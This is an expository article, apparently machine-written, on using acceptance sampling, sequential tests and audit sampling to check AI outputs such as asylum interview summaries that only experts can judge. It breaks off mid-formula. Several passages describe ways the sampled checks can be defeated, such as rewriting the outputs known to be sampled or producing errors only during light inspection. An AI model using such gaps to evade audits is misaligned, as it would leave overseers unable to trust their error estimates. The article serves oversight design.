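# Acceptance sampling and random audits of AI output that cannot be certified item by item

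## AI outputs that only an expert can judge, and the idea of checking a sample

Acceptance sampling is a method for deciding whether to accept a large set of items after examining only some of them. An inspector picks items at random, checks each one fully, and accepts or rejects the whole set based on how many are faulty. Manufacturers have used the method for about a century. It matters for AI because language models now write more case summaries, legal memos, research analyses and code than any staff of experts could read, and an expert's reading is the only real test for much of this material.

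Acceptance sampling developed in the 1920s at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the engineer Harold Dodge, later joined by Harry Romig, wanted to know how many items in a large delivery an inspector had to examine. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to protect the buyer at the lowest inspection expense. According to a textbook's *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*, the two men completed sampling tables for US Army Ordnance in 1942. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the common example of bullets. Test-firing every bullet would leave none to ship, but if none are tested, defective ones may fail in battle. Reading an AI-written memo does not destroy it, but NIST also recommends sampling when full inspection costs too much or takes too long, and both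 are often true of AI output.

### Why nobody can certify these outputs one at a time

A computer can judge some AI output. A proof checker can verify a formal proof line by line, and a set of tests can catch a program that sorts a list wrongly. This works because someone has written a specification, a statement of what counts as correct that is exact enough for a machine to apply.

A case summary has no such specification. Many different summaries of the same file would be acceptable. A summary's soundness depends largely on whether it includes the facts that matter to the decision, and only someone who knows the file can judge that. The same is true of legal memos, research analyses, and code when nobody has written down everything it must do.

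Developers increasingly let models write the unit tests, answer keys and grading rubrics used to decide whether other models' work is correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether a model can write the missing specification, meaning one that covers the whole range of acceptable answers. When the attempts failed, it was mostly because the model left out acceptable answers. Local review did not reliably expose these gaps, and asking the same model to repair its own work did not close them.

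Partial automatic checks help, but a person still has to make the final judgment. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) audited 610 AI-written programs for electrical power-system problems. All had already passed an automatic comparison of their numerical results, but a program can produce the right number while modelling the wrong situation. Five further automatic checks flagged suspicious programs. They were sensitive enough to prioritise programs for review but too imprecise to determine whether a program was valid. Two engineers therefore reviewed the flagged programs independently, and the review also covered every unflagged program. Part of their job was to use engineering judgment to decide whether a departure from the reference solution was an equivalent calculation or a change in the physical scenario.

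A qualified person has to read these outputs, and there are too many to read them all. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) observe that AI-generated work enters scientific and organisational workflows faster than people can check it, and they propose measuring the resources needed for verification as a separate quantity. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes faster than colleagues without one, a saving of 32%, which implies that those without a summary took about 72 minutes. If a checker needs anything like that long to compare a summary with its transcript, checking every summary takes more time than the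 tool saves.

A tempting economy is to check a little of every document instead of all of a few. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked out what such a partial check is worth. Take a document with 40 factual claims, 2 of them false, and a checker who verifies 5 claims drawn at random. The document passes if none of the 5 is false, and the probability of that is

(38 choose 5) / (40 choose 5) ≈ 0.76.

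If 2 of a document's 80 claims are false, a random check of 5 claims has a 0.88 chance of missing both. For a reader who first thought the document was as likely to be reliable as not, a pass raises the probability that it is reliable from 0.5 to only about 0.53. Raising it to 0.8 would require checking 40 of the 80 claims, compared with 5 in a 10-claim document that also has 2 false ones. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on documents assembled from labelled claims in a fact-checking dataset, but this result was almost certain because the draws were random and the checker never erred. In real documents, errors also cluster and some claims matter more than others. Even so, a few errors in a long, mostly correct text are easy to miss unless somebody reads nearly all of it.

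### Batches, errors and confidence

The alternative is to read some documents completely and draw conclusions about the rest of the batch. A *batch*, or *lot*, is a set of outputs produced under the same conditions and accepted or rejected together. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a manual for military purchasing that also covered records and administrative procedures, called for batches of a single type of product "manufactured under essentially the same conditions, and at essentially the same time". For AI output, this would mean the same model, the same instructions and the same kind of source material. If the supplier changes the model mid-month, that month's output forms two batches.

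The Department of Defense could define a defect as a departure from specified requirements. Where nobody can write the requirements down, an expert's judgement has to replace them, so an *error* is anything in an output that the responsible expert would send back. Errors come in three grades, which roughly follow the military division into minor, major and critical defects. A *minor* error hardly affects the use of the document, a *serious* one makes it unfit for its purpose or leads to a wrong decision, and a *disastrous* one causes far greater harm. The *error rate* is the share of outputs, in a batch or from a process, that contain an error of a stated grade. An error rate means little without a grade, because the same batch can have a high rate of minor errors and a very low rate of disastrous ones.

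*Expert review* means a qualified person's full check of one output. It serves as the yardstick even though experts miss things, disagree with each other, and reach results that depend heavily on what they were told to look for. For example, in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) found from official disclosures that a summary fails the Home Office's review if specialists judge it useless for orienting themselves in a case or give it a low score for factual consistency. The marking form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary omits the interview's most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A specialist free to reject any summary that omits a central fact might well report a higher error rate for the same documents.

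A *random sample* is a set of outputs chosen by chance, with every output in the batch equally likely to be chosen. The *confidence level* describes how often conclusions from such samples are correct. Suppose an organisation reports with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its summaries contain a serious error. This means that, whatever the true error rate, the procedure would give an upper limit above that rate for at least 95% of possible random samples. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular batch has an error rate below 1%. That probability also depends on what one believed before the review, which is why Bańka and Chudziak had to start from even odds.

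### An invented batch of 50,000 summaries

In a hypothetical case, an AI writes 50,000 case summaries a month, and each month's output forms one batch. At $120 an hour, a 30-minute expert review costs $60. Reviewing the whole batch would cost $3 million and take 25,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than 150 people.

The true state of the batch is as follows, with each faulty summary counted once, under its worst error.

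| Worst error | Share of batch | Number of summaries | Cost of each if uncaught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4% | 2,000 | $50 | $100,000 |
| Serious | 0.1% | 50 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Disastrous | 0.002% | 1 | $50 million | $50 million |

The remaining 47,949 summaries are sound. The organisation knows none of these numbers in advance and can learn about them only by paying $60 for each check. One summary in 50,000 accounts for about 98% of the possible loss, which makes sampling difficult. The Department of Defense designed its sampling plans for acceptable defect rates of 0.01% and above, but the disastrous error here has a rate of only 0.002%.

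### The item, the batch and the process

Discussions of checking AI output often conflate three questions: whether a particular item is sound, whether the batch is good enough, and whether the process that made the batch is good enough. Checking a random sample helps answer the questions about the batch and the process, but it does not settle whether any unread item is sound.

Suppose experts review 300 of the 50,000 summaries and the organisation accepts the batch, leaving 49,700 unread. The sample suggests that an unread summary picked at random has roughly a 4% chance of containing some error, but this doesn't tell the person whose case it describes whether their summary is correct. Accepting a batch also does not excuse the faults in it. The Department of Defense told its suppliers explicitly that an agreed quality level gave them no right to deliver any defective unit.

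The organisation must decide whether to release the whole batch of summaries, send it all back, or pay for more reviews. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for making this decision, not for estimating the batch's quality. An organisation using AI will usually want an estimate too, and it can get one from the same random sample with a different calculation. Before the reviews begin, the organisation has to set its own limit for what counts as "good enough", based on the consequences of errors.

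Judging the process means predicting the quality of future summaries, such as next month's, and a sample helps with that only while conditions stay the same. In the Home Office's 2024 pilot, specialists read every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. That figure was about as firm as human readers can give for the pilot's own summaries, but it was much weaker as a forecast. The two casework units in the summarisation pilot took part because they were available, and the Home Office cautioned that the pilot units did not represent all units.

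The tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Specialists have since checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%. They gave 56 failed or flagged summaries a second review, and 30 failed again. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, concludes that error rates are higher than in the pilot. The pilot used different rules for failing a summary, which may explain part of the gap. But the later rule on omissions looks more lenient, if anything, which makes the higher figure more worrying.

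The Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries, based on an estimated total of about 70,000. It is right that almost nobody's summary was checked. But the percentage is less relevant to judging the batch as a whole, because the strength of a random sample depends mainly on how many items the experts review and hardly at all on the share of a large batch that they review.

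A single batch gives little evidence about a process, so the military system based its rules on runs of batches. If a supplier had two batches rejected out of any five in a row, inspection became stricter. If five batches were rejected under the stricter inspection, acceptance stopped until the supplier had corrected the cause.

### Why chance must choose, and when

The conclusions above hold only if the sample is random. In the invented example, the organisation would first close the batch, so that nobody can rewrite or regenerate a summary, then number the summaries from 1 to 50,000 and have a computer pick at random. The experts would review every summary picked, however tedious, with no substitutions. Random selection matters because it is unrelated to quality. Any one long, confusing case is as likely to be picked as any one simple case. The organisation could also divide the batch into,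 say, asylum and family cases and sample each in proportion to its size, as long as the selection within each part is random.

The timing of the draw also matters. If the people who run the AI can still change the summaries when they learn which 300 the experts will read, they can have those 300 rewritten by a better model or corrected by hand. Favorable reviews would then be no evidence about the quality of the other 49,700. Someone on the reviewing side who dislikes the first result could also quietly draw another sample. The audit of power-system code guarded against this by drawing its samples before any review began, using fixed seeds, which are starting numbers that make a computer's random draw repeatable.

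Compare what happens when people choose. Suppose a supervisor in the invented organisation pulls out 200 summaries that look suspicious and finds errors in 60. The 30% is a true figure for those 200 and a wildly wrong one for the batch, where the rate is about 4%. A colleague who takes the 200 shortest summaries because they are quick to read may find nothing at all, and be just as misled. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) kept the two kinds of evidence apart. From 500 claims that an automatic verifier had approved, a simple screen flagged 22 for closer inspection, and the researchers drew 120 at random from the other 478. They reported the groups separately, because pooling them would have overstated the error rate. (One could still combine them by giving the flagged group a weight of 22 in 500 and the random group a weight of 478 in 500.)

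Voluntary reports usually understate the error rate. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that staff could flag errors in the Home Office's policy-search tool through a dedicated inbox, and that the department was setting out the same approach for the summaries (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. That is one report per 10,000 summaries, based on an estimated total of 70,000, whereas more than one in five summaries failed the specialists' own check. The seven reports can prove that faulty summaries exist and may help someone repair a particular fault, but they cannot show that faults are rare, because nobody knows how many caseworkers missed an error or noticed one and didn't report it.

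## How many clean reviews it takes to accept a batch

If experts find no errors in a random sample, that is evidence that errors are rare, whereas receiving few complaints proves little. A short calculation shows how strong the evidence from the sample is.

### Samples with no errors

If a share p of the summaries in a large batch contain a serious or disastrous error, the probability that n randomly chosen summaries are all free of such errors is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a random sample of 299 would contain no such errors slightly less than 5% of the time. An organisation whose experts read 299 randomly chosen summaries and find no such errors can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the rate of these errors in the batch is below 1%.

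The same reasoning gives an upper bound for any number of clean reviews. The bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for groups of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a particular complication can rule out only a risk above about 6%.

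The organisation can use the bound to decide whether to accept the batch. Under a zero-error plan, it accepts the batch only if the sample contains no error of the chosen grade. At $60 a review, the plans for the invented batch cost the following.

| Bound on the error rate, at 95% confidence | Clean reviews needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $3,540 |
| 1% | 299 | $17,940 |
| 0.5% | 598 | $35,880 |
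| 0.1% | 2,995 | $179,700 |

A bound ten times as tight requires about ten times as many clean reviews. The table also assumes that experts notice every error in what they read. If they caught only four in five errors, 299 clean reviews would support a bound of about 1.25% rather than 1%.

Zero-error plans protect the user of the summaries well, but they often reject good batches. A batch with a true error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, passes the 299-review plan only 55% of the time. The invented batch has a rate of about 0.1% and would pass 74% of the time, so the organisation would reject such a batch in roughly one month out of four, even though its error rate is about a tenth of the limit. For a batch to pass 95% of the time, no more than about one summary in 5,800 could contain a serious error.

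After finding one error in 299 summaries, a manager may want to keep reading, since a single error hardly proves the batch is bad. A plan that allows one error can support the same 1% bound with 473 reviews, but the organisation has to choose that plan before it starts. If it reviews 299, finds an error and only then extends the review to 473, a bad batch has two chances to pass, and the probability of accepting a batch with a true error rate of 1% rises from 5% to 7.6%. Extending again to 628 reviews with two errors allowed raises it to 9.3%, although that plan would also be sound if chosen at the start.

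### Allowing a few errors

A fairer plan starts from two error rates: an *acceptable rate*, at which the organisation wants the batch to pass almost every time, and a *rejectable rate*, at which it wants the batch to fail almost every time. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one at the rejectable rate. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives standard values of 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk.

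Suppose the organisation now counts errors of every grade, and sets its acceptable rate at 1% and its rejectable rate at 5%. It needs a sample size n and a maximum number of errors c. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* writes the two requirements as a pair of equations with no simple direct solution, but trial and error works well enough. When errors are rare, the number found in a sample roughly follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m = np, the probability of finding exactly k errors is

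e^(−m) × m^k / k!

For each value of c, we can find the smallest sample size at which a batch with a 5% defect rate passes at most 10% of the time, then calculate how often a batch with a 1% defect rate would pass.

| Errors allowed | Reviews needed | Chance that a batch at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 63% |
| 1 | 78 | 82% |
| 2 | 107 | 91% |
| 3 | 134 | 95% |

The plan that meets both requirements therefore accepts a batch if 134 reviews find at most 3 errors, and the reviews cost $8,040. For a batch of 1,000, *Attribute Sampling Plans* calculates exactly that this plan passes a batch with a 1% error rate 96.6% of the time and one with a 5% error rate 7.8% of the time.

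The plan's operating characteristic curve gives the chance of accepting a batch at any other error rate. A batch with no errors always passes, and one with a 1% error rate passes 95% of the time. The chance then drops quickly, to 72% at an error rate of 2%, 43% at 3%, 22% at 4% and 10% at 5%, before flattening out towards zero. A batch has an even chance of passing at an error rate of about 2.7%.

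The weak point is the long slope in the middle of the curve. Counting all grades, the invented batch has an error rate of 4.1%, four times the acceptable rate, and it still passes one time in five. If someone responds to a rejection by quietly drawing a new sample, the chance of passing at least once rises to 36%. Only reading the whole batch would make the curve drop straight down, and even a somewhat steeper curve requires a much larger sample. In another of the textbook's examples, for a batch of 500 with an acceptable rate of 5%, lowering the rejectable rate from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 to 226.

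An organisation can use different plans for different kinds of error. The Department of Defense let inspectors set different limits for different groups of defects. The invented organisation could read 299 summaries, reject the batch if any contains a serious error, and apply a higher limit to minor errors in the same 299.

### Small batches and unread remainders

The calculations so far treat the batch as endless, so that removing one summary doesn't change the odds for the next. In a real batch it does, slightly. If D of the N outputs are faulty, the exact probability that a sample of n misses all of them is

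(N − D choose n) / (N choose n).

This is a case of the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes draws without replacement. The correction always reduces the number of reviews, but it matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the batch. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a zero-error plan needs these samples:

| Outputs in the batch | Clean reviews needed |
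|---|---|
| 200 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| 50,000 | 298 |
| No limit | 299 |

For the invented batch, the correction saves one review, or $60. At the tighter bound of 0.1%, it saves 88 reviews, because 2,907 are enough where the simpler formula gives 2,995. The table also shows why a rule such as "review 10% of everything" works badly. A batch of 200 would get only 20 reviews, far too few to support a 1% bound, and a batch of 50,000 would get 5,000, about seventeen times as many as it needs.

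In a small batch, the quality of the unread part can differ noticeably from the quality of the whole, though in large batches the difference almost disappears. *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) examines this for tests that ruin the item, so that only the untested items can be used. In one example, a standard plan meant to guard against a 2% fault rate accepts a batch of 90 after 50 clean tests. If every possible number of faulty items was equally likely beforehand, there is still a 44% chance that at least one of the 40 untested items is faulty, and one is enough to put their fault rate above 2%. Expert review doesn't destroy a summary, but the same calculation applies to the 40 summaries that reach readers unreviewed.

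With a starting assumption of this kind, an organisation can also state a probability about the batch itself, which a confidence level does not provide. Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, did this for a database of 300 records. After 50 checks with no errors, they could state a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of the records were wrong. To reach the same probability, they needed 77 checks if they found one error and 101 if they found two. They too treated every number of wrong records as equally likely in advance, which may seem too pessimistic for a well-run database. Their reason was that a single systematic fault could spoil any number of records. A badly worded instruction to an AI could do the same to a batch of its output.

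### Stopping early

Reviewers seem to have little reason to finish a sample of 134 if the first fifty summaries are all clean, or if five of the first ten are faulty. *Double sampling* is the simplest way to stop early. In the version in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, experts first read 88 outputs. They accept the batch if they find at most 1 error and reject it if they find 4 or more. If they find 2 or 3, they read another 88 and accept the batch if the total across both samples is at most 4. The consumer's risk is almost the same as with the single sample of 134, the producer's risk is slightly lower, and a batch with a 1% error rate needs about 106 reviews on average.

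The statistician Abraham Wald extended the idea in the 1940s with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which allows a decision after every review. After each one, the reviewer divides the probability of the results so far if the error rate is 5% by their probability if it is 1%. Each clean review multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each error multiplies it by 5. With a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, the organisation accepts the batch when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, about 0.105, and rejects it when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, which is 18. While the ratio is between these limits, the organisation reviews another summary.

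For the invented batch, the organisation can accept after 55 clean reviews, at a cost of $3,300. Each error postpones acceptance by about 40 reviews, to 95 with one error and 135 with two. The organisation can reject the batch after two errors in the first 9 reviews, three in the first 49 or four in the first 90. Accendo Reliability, a reliability engineering website, finds that 37 clean reviews are enough to accept with the same two error rates but looser risks of 10% and 20%.

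By Wald's approximation, a batch with a true rate of 1% takes about 81 reviews on average, and one with a true rate of 5% takes about 57. Wald built the repeated looks at the data into the limits, so they don't inflate the risks as they do when a manager extends a disappointing sample. The drawback is that the ratio can stay between the limits for a long time if the batch's true rate is between 1% and 5%. The average for such a batch is still below 134 reviews, but an unlucky run can take many more.

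### Reviewing a continuous stream

All these plans need a closed batch that can wait for a verdict. If caseworkers receive each summary as soon as the AI has written it, there may be no batch to hold back. Harold Dodge published a plan for this situation in 1943, with a factory's conveyor belt in mind. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Laboratories, describes the steps, which for AI output would be:

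1. Experts review every output in the order in which the AI produces it.
2. When i outputs in a row have been clean, the experts switch to reviewing a randomly chosen fraction f.
3. When they find an error in one of the chosen outputs, they go back to reviewing everything until i in a row are clean again.

In this example, i = 100, f = 1%, and the experts correct every error they find. At a steady error rate p, a period of sampling lasts on average 1/(fp) outputs, and a period of full review lasts on average (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) outputs. We can use these two lengths to calculate how much the experts read and how many errors get through.

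| True error rate | Share of outputs reviewed | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 3.5% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 63% | 1.8% |

When the AI does badly, the experts review more and catch more, so the output that reaches the caseworkers is worst when the AI's error rate is moderate. The highest average error rate in that output, here about 2.6%, is the *average outgoing quality limit*, which Dodge designed his plan to guarantee.

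The guarantee relied on a stable process. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that another limit holds without that assumption, though it can be far weaker. If a process made no errors during full review and nothing but errors during sampling, then after every 100 clean outputs, an average of 99 faulty ones would get through before the experts picked one. Almost half of all outputs would then reach the caseworkers with an error. No ordinary process behaves like this, but an AI whose instructions change just after a run of clean outputs could come close for a while.

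Staffing is a problem too. The hypothetical AI writes about 1,670 summaries a day. Ten experts who each spend half an hour per summary can review 160 in an eight-hour day, so each return to full review would force the organisation to hold back most new summaries until reviewers had found 100 clean ones in a row.

### Stricter and lighter inspection over time

The military rules for runs of batches apply the same idea to closed batches. Inspection starts at the *normal* level and moves to a stricter level, called *tightened*, after repeated rejections. Under the Department of Defense rules, five acceptances in a row return it to normal. After ten acceptances in a row, a supplier can move to *reduced* inspection, which uses smaller samples, if the samples contained few enough defects in total, production is steady and reduced inspection seems desirable. One rejected batch ends reduced inspection.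 The rules apply to each class of defect separately, so a supplier can be on reduced inspection for minor defects and tightened inspection for major ones.

The Department cancelled the manual in February 1995 and pointed buyers to civilian standards, as EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995) records. One of its military successors, *MIL-STD-1916*, lets a supplier return from tightened to normal inspection only after it has corrected the cause of the defects and had five batches accepted. The current international version is the third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), which replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. Its main addition is *skip-lot* inspection, in which inspectors check only some randomly chosen batches from a producer with a long record of good quality. ISO also removed the printed operating characteristic curves and now explains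 how users can calculate their own. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), the 2003 United States standard that grew out of the military manual was still active in April 2026, and its custodians planned to revise it in line with the new ISO edition.

ISO lists records and administrative procedures among the things the standard covers, so case summaries are an ordinary use of it. But with monthly batches, the invented organisation would need at least ten months to qualify for reduced inspection, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then. Daily batches would shorten this to ten days, but each would need nearly as many reviews as a monthly one. At 134 reviews a day, a 30-day month would cost $241,200 instead of $8,040.

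### Where AI output strains the assumptions

ISO intends its rules for a series of batches from one producer using one production process. If there are several producers or processes, it tells users to apply the rules to each separately. An organisation can easily fail to do this with AI output, because summaries made in quite different ways look alike and end up in the same folder.

Suppose 45,000 of the summaries concern asylum cases and have an error rate of 0.5%, while the other 5,000 concern family cases and have an error rate of 10%. The combined error rate is 1.45%, and the plan of 134 reviews with at most 3 errors passes the combined batch 87% of the time. Under the same plan, the family cases alone would pass less than 0.1% of the time. The combined sample correctly measures the whole batch but can hide the high error rate in family cases. Sampling the two groups separately would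 expose the problem but require a second sample.

An unannounced model or prompt update has a similar effect. If the supplier changes the model halfway through the month, about 150 of 300 randomly chosen summaries come from each version. A clean sample still supports a bound of about 1% for the whole month, but only about 2% for the new version, which will write next month's summaries. Waiting until the end of the month also delays the discovery of a bad update. The Department of Defense allowed inspectors to draw the sample while the batch was still in production. If they reached the rejection number early, they rejected everything made so far, and the supplier had to find and correct the cause before starting a new batch. This would suit AI output well, as long as the outputs the experts read are chosen at random and the supplier can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

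BSI's page *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* notes that such plans assume faults occur randomly and independently, which is a problem when errors come in groups. If one fault in an item is likely to cause others, it advises classing the whole item as sound or faulty. This handles grouped errors within a single summary, but AI errors also repeat across summaries. A model that misreads one version of an interview form will probably misread it every time.

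How much this matters depends on how the organisation draws its sample. If it picks 300 summaries individually from the closed batch, each with an equal chance, the bound for that batch holds however the errors are grouped. But it may be more convenient to pick 30 interviewing officers and read 10 summaries from each. Summaries from the same officer tend to be sound or faulty together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the summaries in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all sound or all faulty together. For groups of m, the usual estimate of the effective sample size is

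n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 reviews are worth about 300/3.7 = 81 independent ones. If all are clean, the upper bound is about 3.6%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent reviews would give. The 300 reviews cost the organisation $18,000, but 81 independent reviews would have provided the same information for less than $5,000.

Even selecting summaries individually does not protect a forecast in this way. If the model misreads a new interview form introduced next month, hundreds of summaries may be wrong at once, and no sample from this month could have revealed the problem.

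### A test on labelled data

The nearest thing to a trial of these methods on AI-related work comes from data annotation, in which people label the examples that developers use to train and test models. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) believed they were the first to apply acceptance sampling to annotation. They observed that most projects had experts check a small sample of labels without justifying its size. A sample of 100 is quite uninformative, because if 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way.

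One study compared acceptance sampling with the usual alternative, estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. It calculated how many checks each approach needed for batches of 1,000, under a strict and a relaxed set of requirements. Wald's sequential test, capped at the size of the single-sample plan, needed the fewest checks, up to about 50% fewer than confidence intervals.

Part of this saving arises because acceptance sampling only decides whether to accept a batch, which is easier than estimating its error rate. The size of the saving also depends on which interval width one treats as equivalent to which pair of risks. An organisation that needs to publish an error rate, or compare two suppliers, can't count on saving the full 50%.

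Klie and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations on each of two public datasets whose errors were already known. One dataset contained news sentences with names marked in them. Of these sentences, 6.4% had errors, well above both rejectable rates. Nearly all the simulated samples led to rejection, and under the strict requirements the sequential test needed 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a single sample.

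The other dataset consisted of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and 2% of its labels were wrong. Under the strict requirements, with an acceptable rate of 1% and a rejectable rate of 3%, the results were inconclusive, as they are with such plans when a batch's error rate falls between the two. The relaxed requirements had an acceptable rate of 2%, almost exactly the true rate. Under these, the sequential test used 620 checks on average without the cap and 155 with it, while a single sample took 305. An organisation that adopts Wald's test should therefore set a cap before it begins.

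These calculations and simulations assumed that the checker never made a mistake. Klie and colleagues recommended trying the methods in live annotation projects and studying further whether errors are independent. A label is also much quicker to check than a case summary, and experts are more likely to agree about it. The savings in the number of checks should also apply to summaries, since they follow from the mathematics, but the assumption of a perfect checker is much less safe for summaries.

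Later work has moved towards AI output itself. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, designs studies in which a model rates every output and people rate only a random part. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, an engineering post from July 2026, applies batches, acceptable rates and switching rules to the code changes and support summaries that AI agents produce. It sensibly advises teams to keep different workflows in separate batches and to tolerate fewer wrong refund decisions than cosmetic slips. But it claims that fixed-percentage rules review too much of small batches and too little of large ones, when the reverse is true. The post shows that engineers are now discussing the method for AI output, though by its own account almost nobody in AI engineering has taken it up. It argues from manufacturing and offers no evidence that the method works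 on agents.

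## How accountants sample when some items matter more than others

The plans so far count errors, so a summary that misstates a $200 payment counts the same as one that misstates a $2 million payment. Financial auditors instead try to put an upper limit on the total misstatement in money, because the error rate doesn't show how large the errors are. If 200 of the 10,000 entries in a company's books are each $10 too high, the error rate is 2% and the accounts are wrong by $2,000. If a single entry is $600,000 too high, the error rate is only 0.01%, but the accounts may mislead anyone who relies on them.

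### What the auditor tries to limit

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor first sets a *tolerable misstatement* for an account. This is the most misstatement the account could contain, combined with misstatements elsewhere, before the financial statements become materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect their users' decisions. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of the international standard, adds that this amount should leave a margin for undetected errors and for small errors that add up.

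The *risk of incorrect acceptance* is the chance that a sample supports the conclusion that an account is free of material misstatement when it is not. It is the consumer's risk of an acceptance plan, with error measured in money. Both regulators are less concerned about incorrect rejection, the opposite mistake, because an auditor who wrongly suspects an account does more work and usually finds that it is sound.

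*Non-sampling risk* is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason. The auditor may misread the evidence or use a procedure that cannot reveal the error. A larger sample does not reduce this risk, which remains even if the auditor examines every item. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make it negligible. (An amended version of the paragraph stating this takes effect on 15 December 2026.) That position is harder to defend for expert review of AI output. In the Home Office's second reviews of failed or flagged summaries, only about half failed again.

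Sampling recorded sales cannot reveal a sale that nobody recorded, and this form of non-sampling risk matters especially for summaries. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies, has auditors look for missing sales by starting from the shipping log and checking that each shipment appears in the accounts (*Financial Audit Manual*, 2026). To test whether recorded expenses are real, they work in the other direction, from the ledger to the invoices. An expert who only traces the statements in an AI summary back to the transcript will find invented statements but miss omissions. To find omissions, the expert has to start with the transcript, note the facts that matter, and look for them in the summary.

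### Giving every dollar the same chance

*Monetary unit sampling* draws individual dollars from an account instead of whole entries. Every dollar is equally likely to be drawn, so a $100,000 entry is a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one.

Suppose an account holds $10 million of entries, the tolerable misstatement is $500,000, and the auditor wants 95% confidence. The tolerable amount is 5% of the dollars, and by the zero-error calculation about 60 clean selections are enough to rule out a rate of 5%. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

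1. Divide $10 million by 60 to get a *sampling interval* of $166,667.
2. List the entries and keep a running total.
3. Pick a random starting dollar between 1 and 166,667, say number 92,400, and then take every 166,667th dollar after it.
4. Check in full every entry that contains a selected dollar.

The start of the list might look like this.

| Entry | Amount | Dollars it covers | Selected dollar |
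|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 1 to 40,000 | None |
| B | $75,000 | 40,001 to 115,000 | 92,400 |
| C | $10,000 | 115,001 to 125,000 | None |
| D | $300,000 | 125,001 to 425,000 | 259,067 |

Entry B had a 45% chance of selection and entry C a 6% chance. Entry D is larger than the sampling interval of $166,667, so it contains a selected dollar wherever the auditor starts, as does every entry of at least that amount. If the account has 10,000 entries, a plain random sample of 60 entries would have a 0.6% chance of including entry D.

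If all the selected entries are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the account is overstated by less than $500,000. Even in the hardest case to detect, where the overstatement consists of $500,000 of small, completely false entries, 60 selections would miss all of them only about 5% of the time.

The method is most efficient when errors are few. GAO auditors use it if they expect misstatements in at most 10% of the units they sample, and use another method if they expect them in more than 30%. Between 10% and 30%, they decide case by case with a sampling specialist. The Home Office's 22% failure rate would be in this range.

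### When an entry is only partly wrong

Most errors make an entry only partly wrong. In a GAO example with a sampling interval of $300,000, an auditor finds a $100 error in a $1,000 entry. The selected dollar represents a whole interval, and the entry is 10% wrong, so the auditor projects a misstatement of 10% of $300,000, or $30,000. The auditor also finds a $50,000 error in a $500,000 entry. That entry is larger than the interval, and the auditor has checked all such entries, so this error counts only as $50,000. The $100 error therefore accounts for more than a third of the projected total of $80,000.

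The projection is a best estimate, and the auditor still needs an upper limit. A common formula, the Stringer bound, gives the limit at 95% confidence as

interval × (3.00 + 1.75 × t₁ + 1.55 × t₂ + …),

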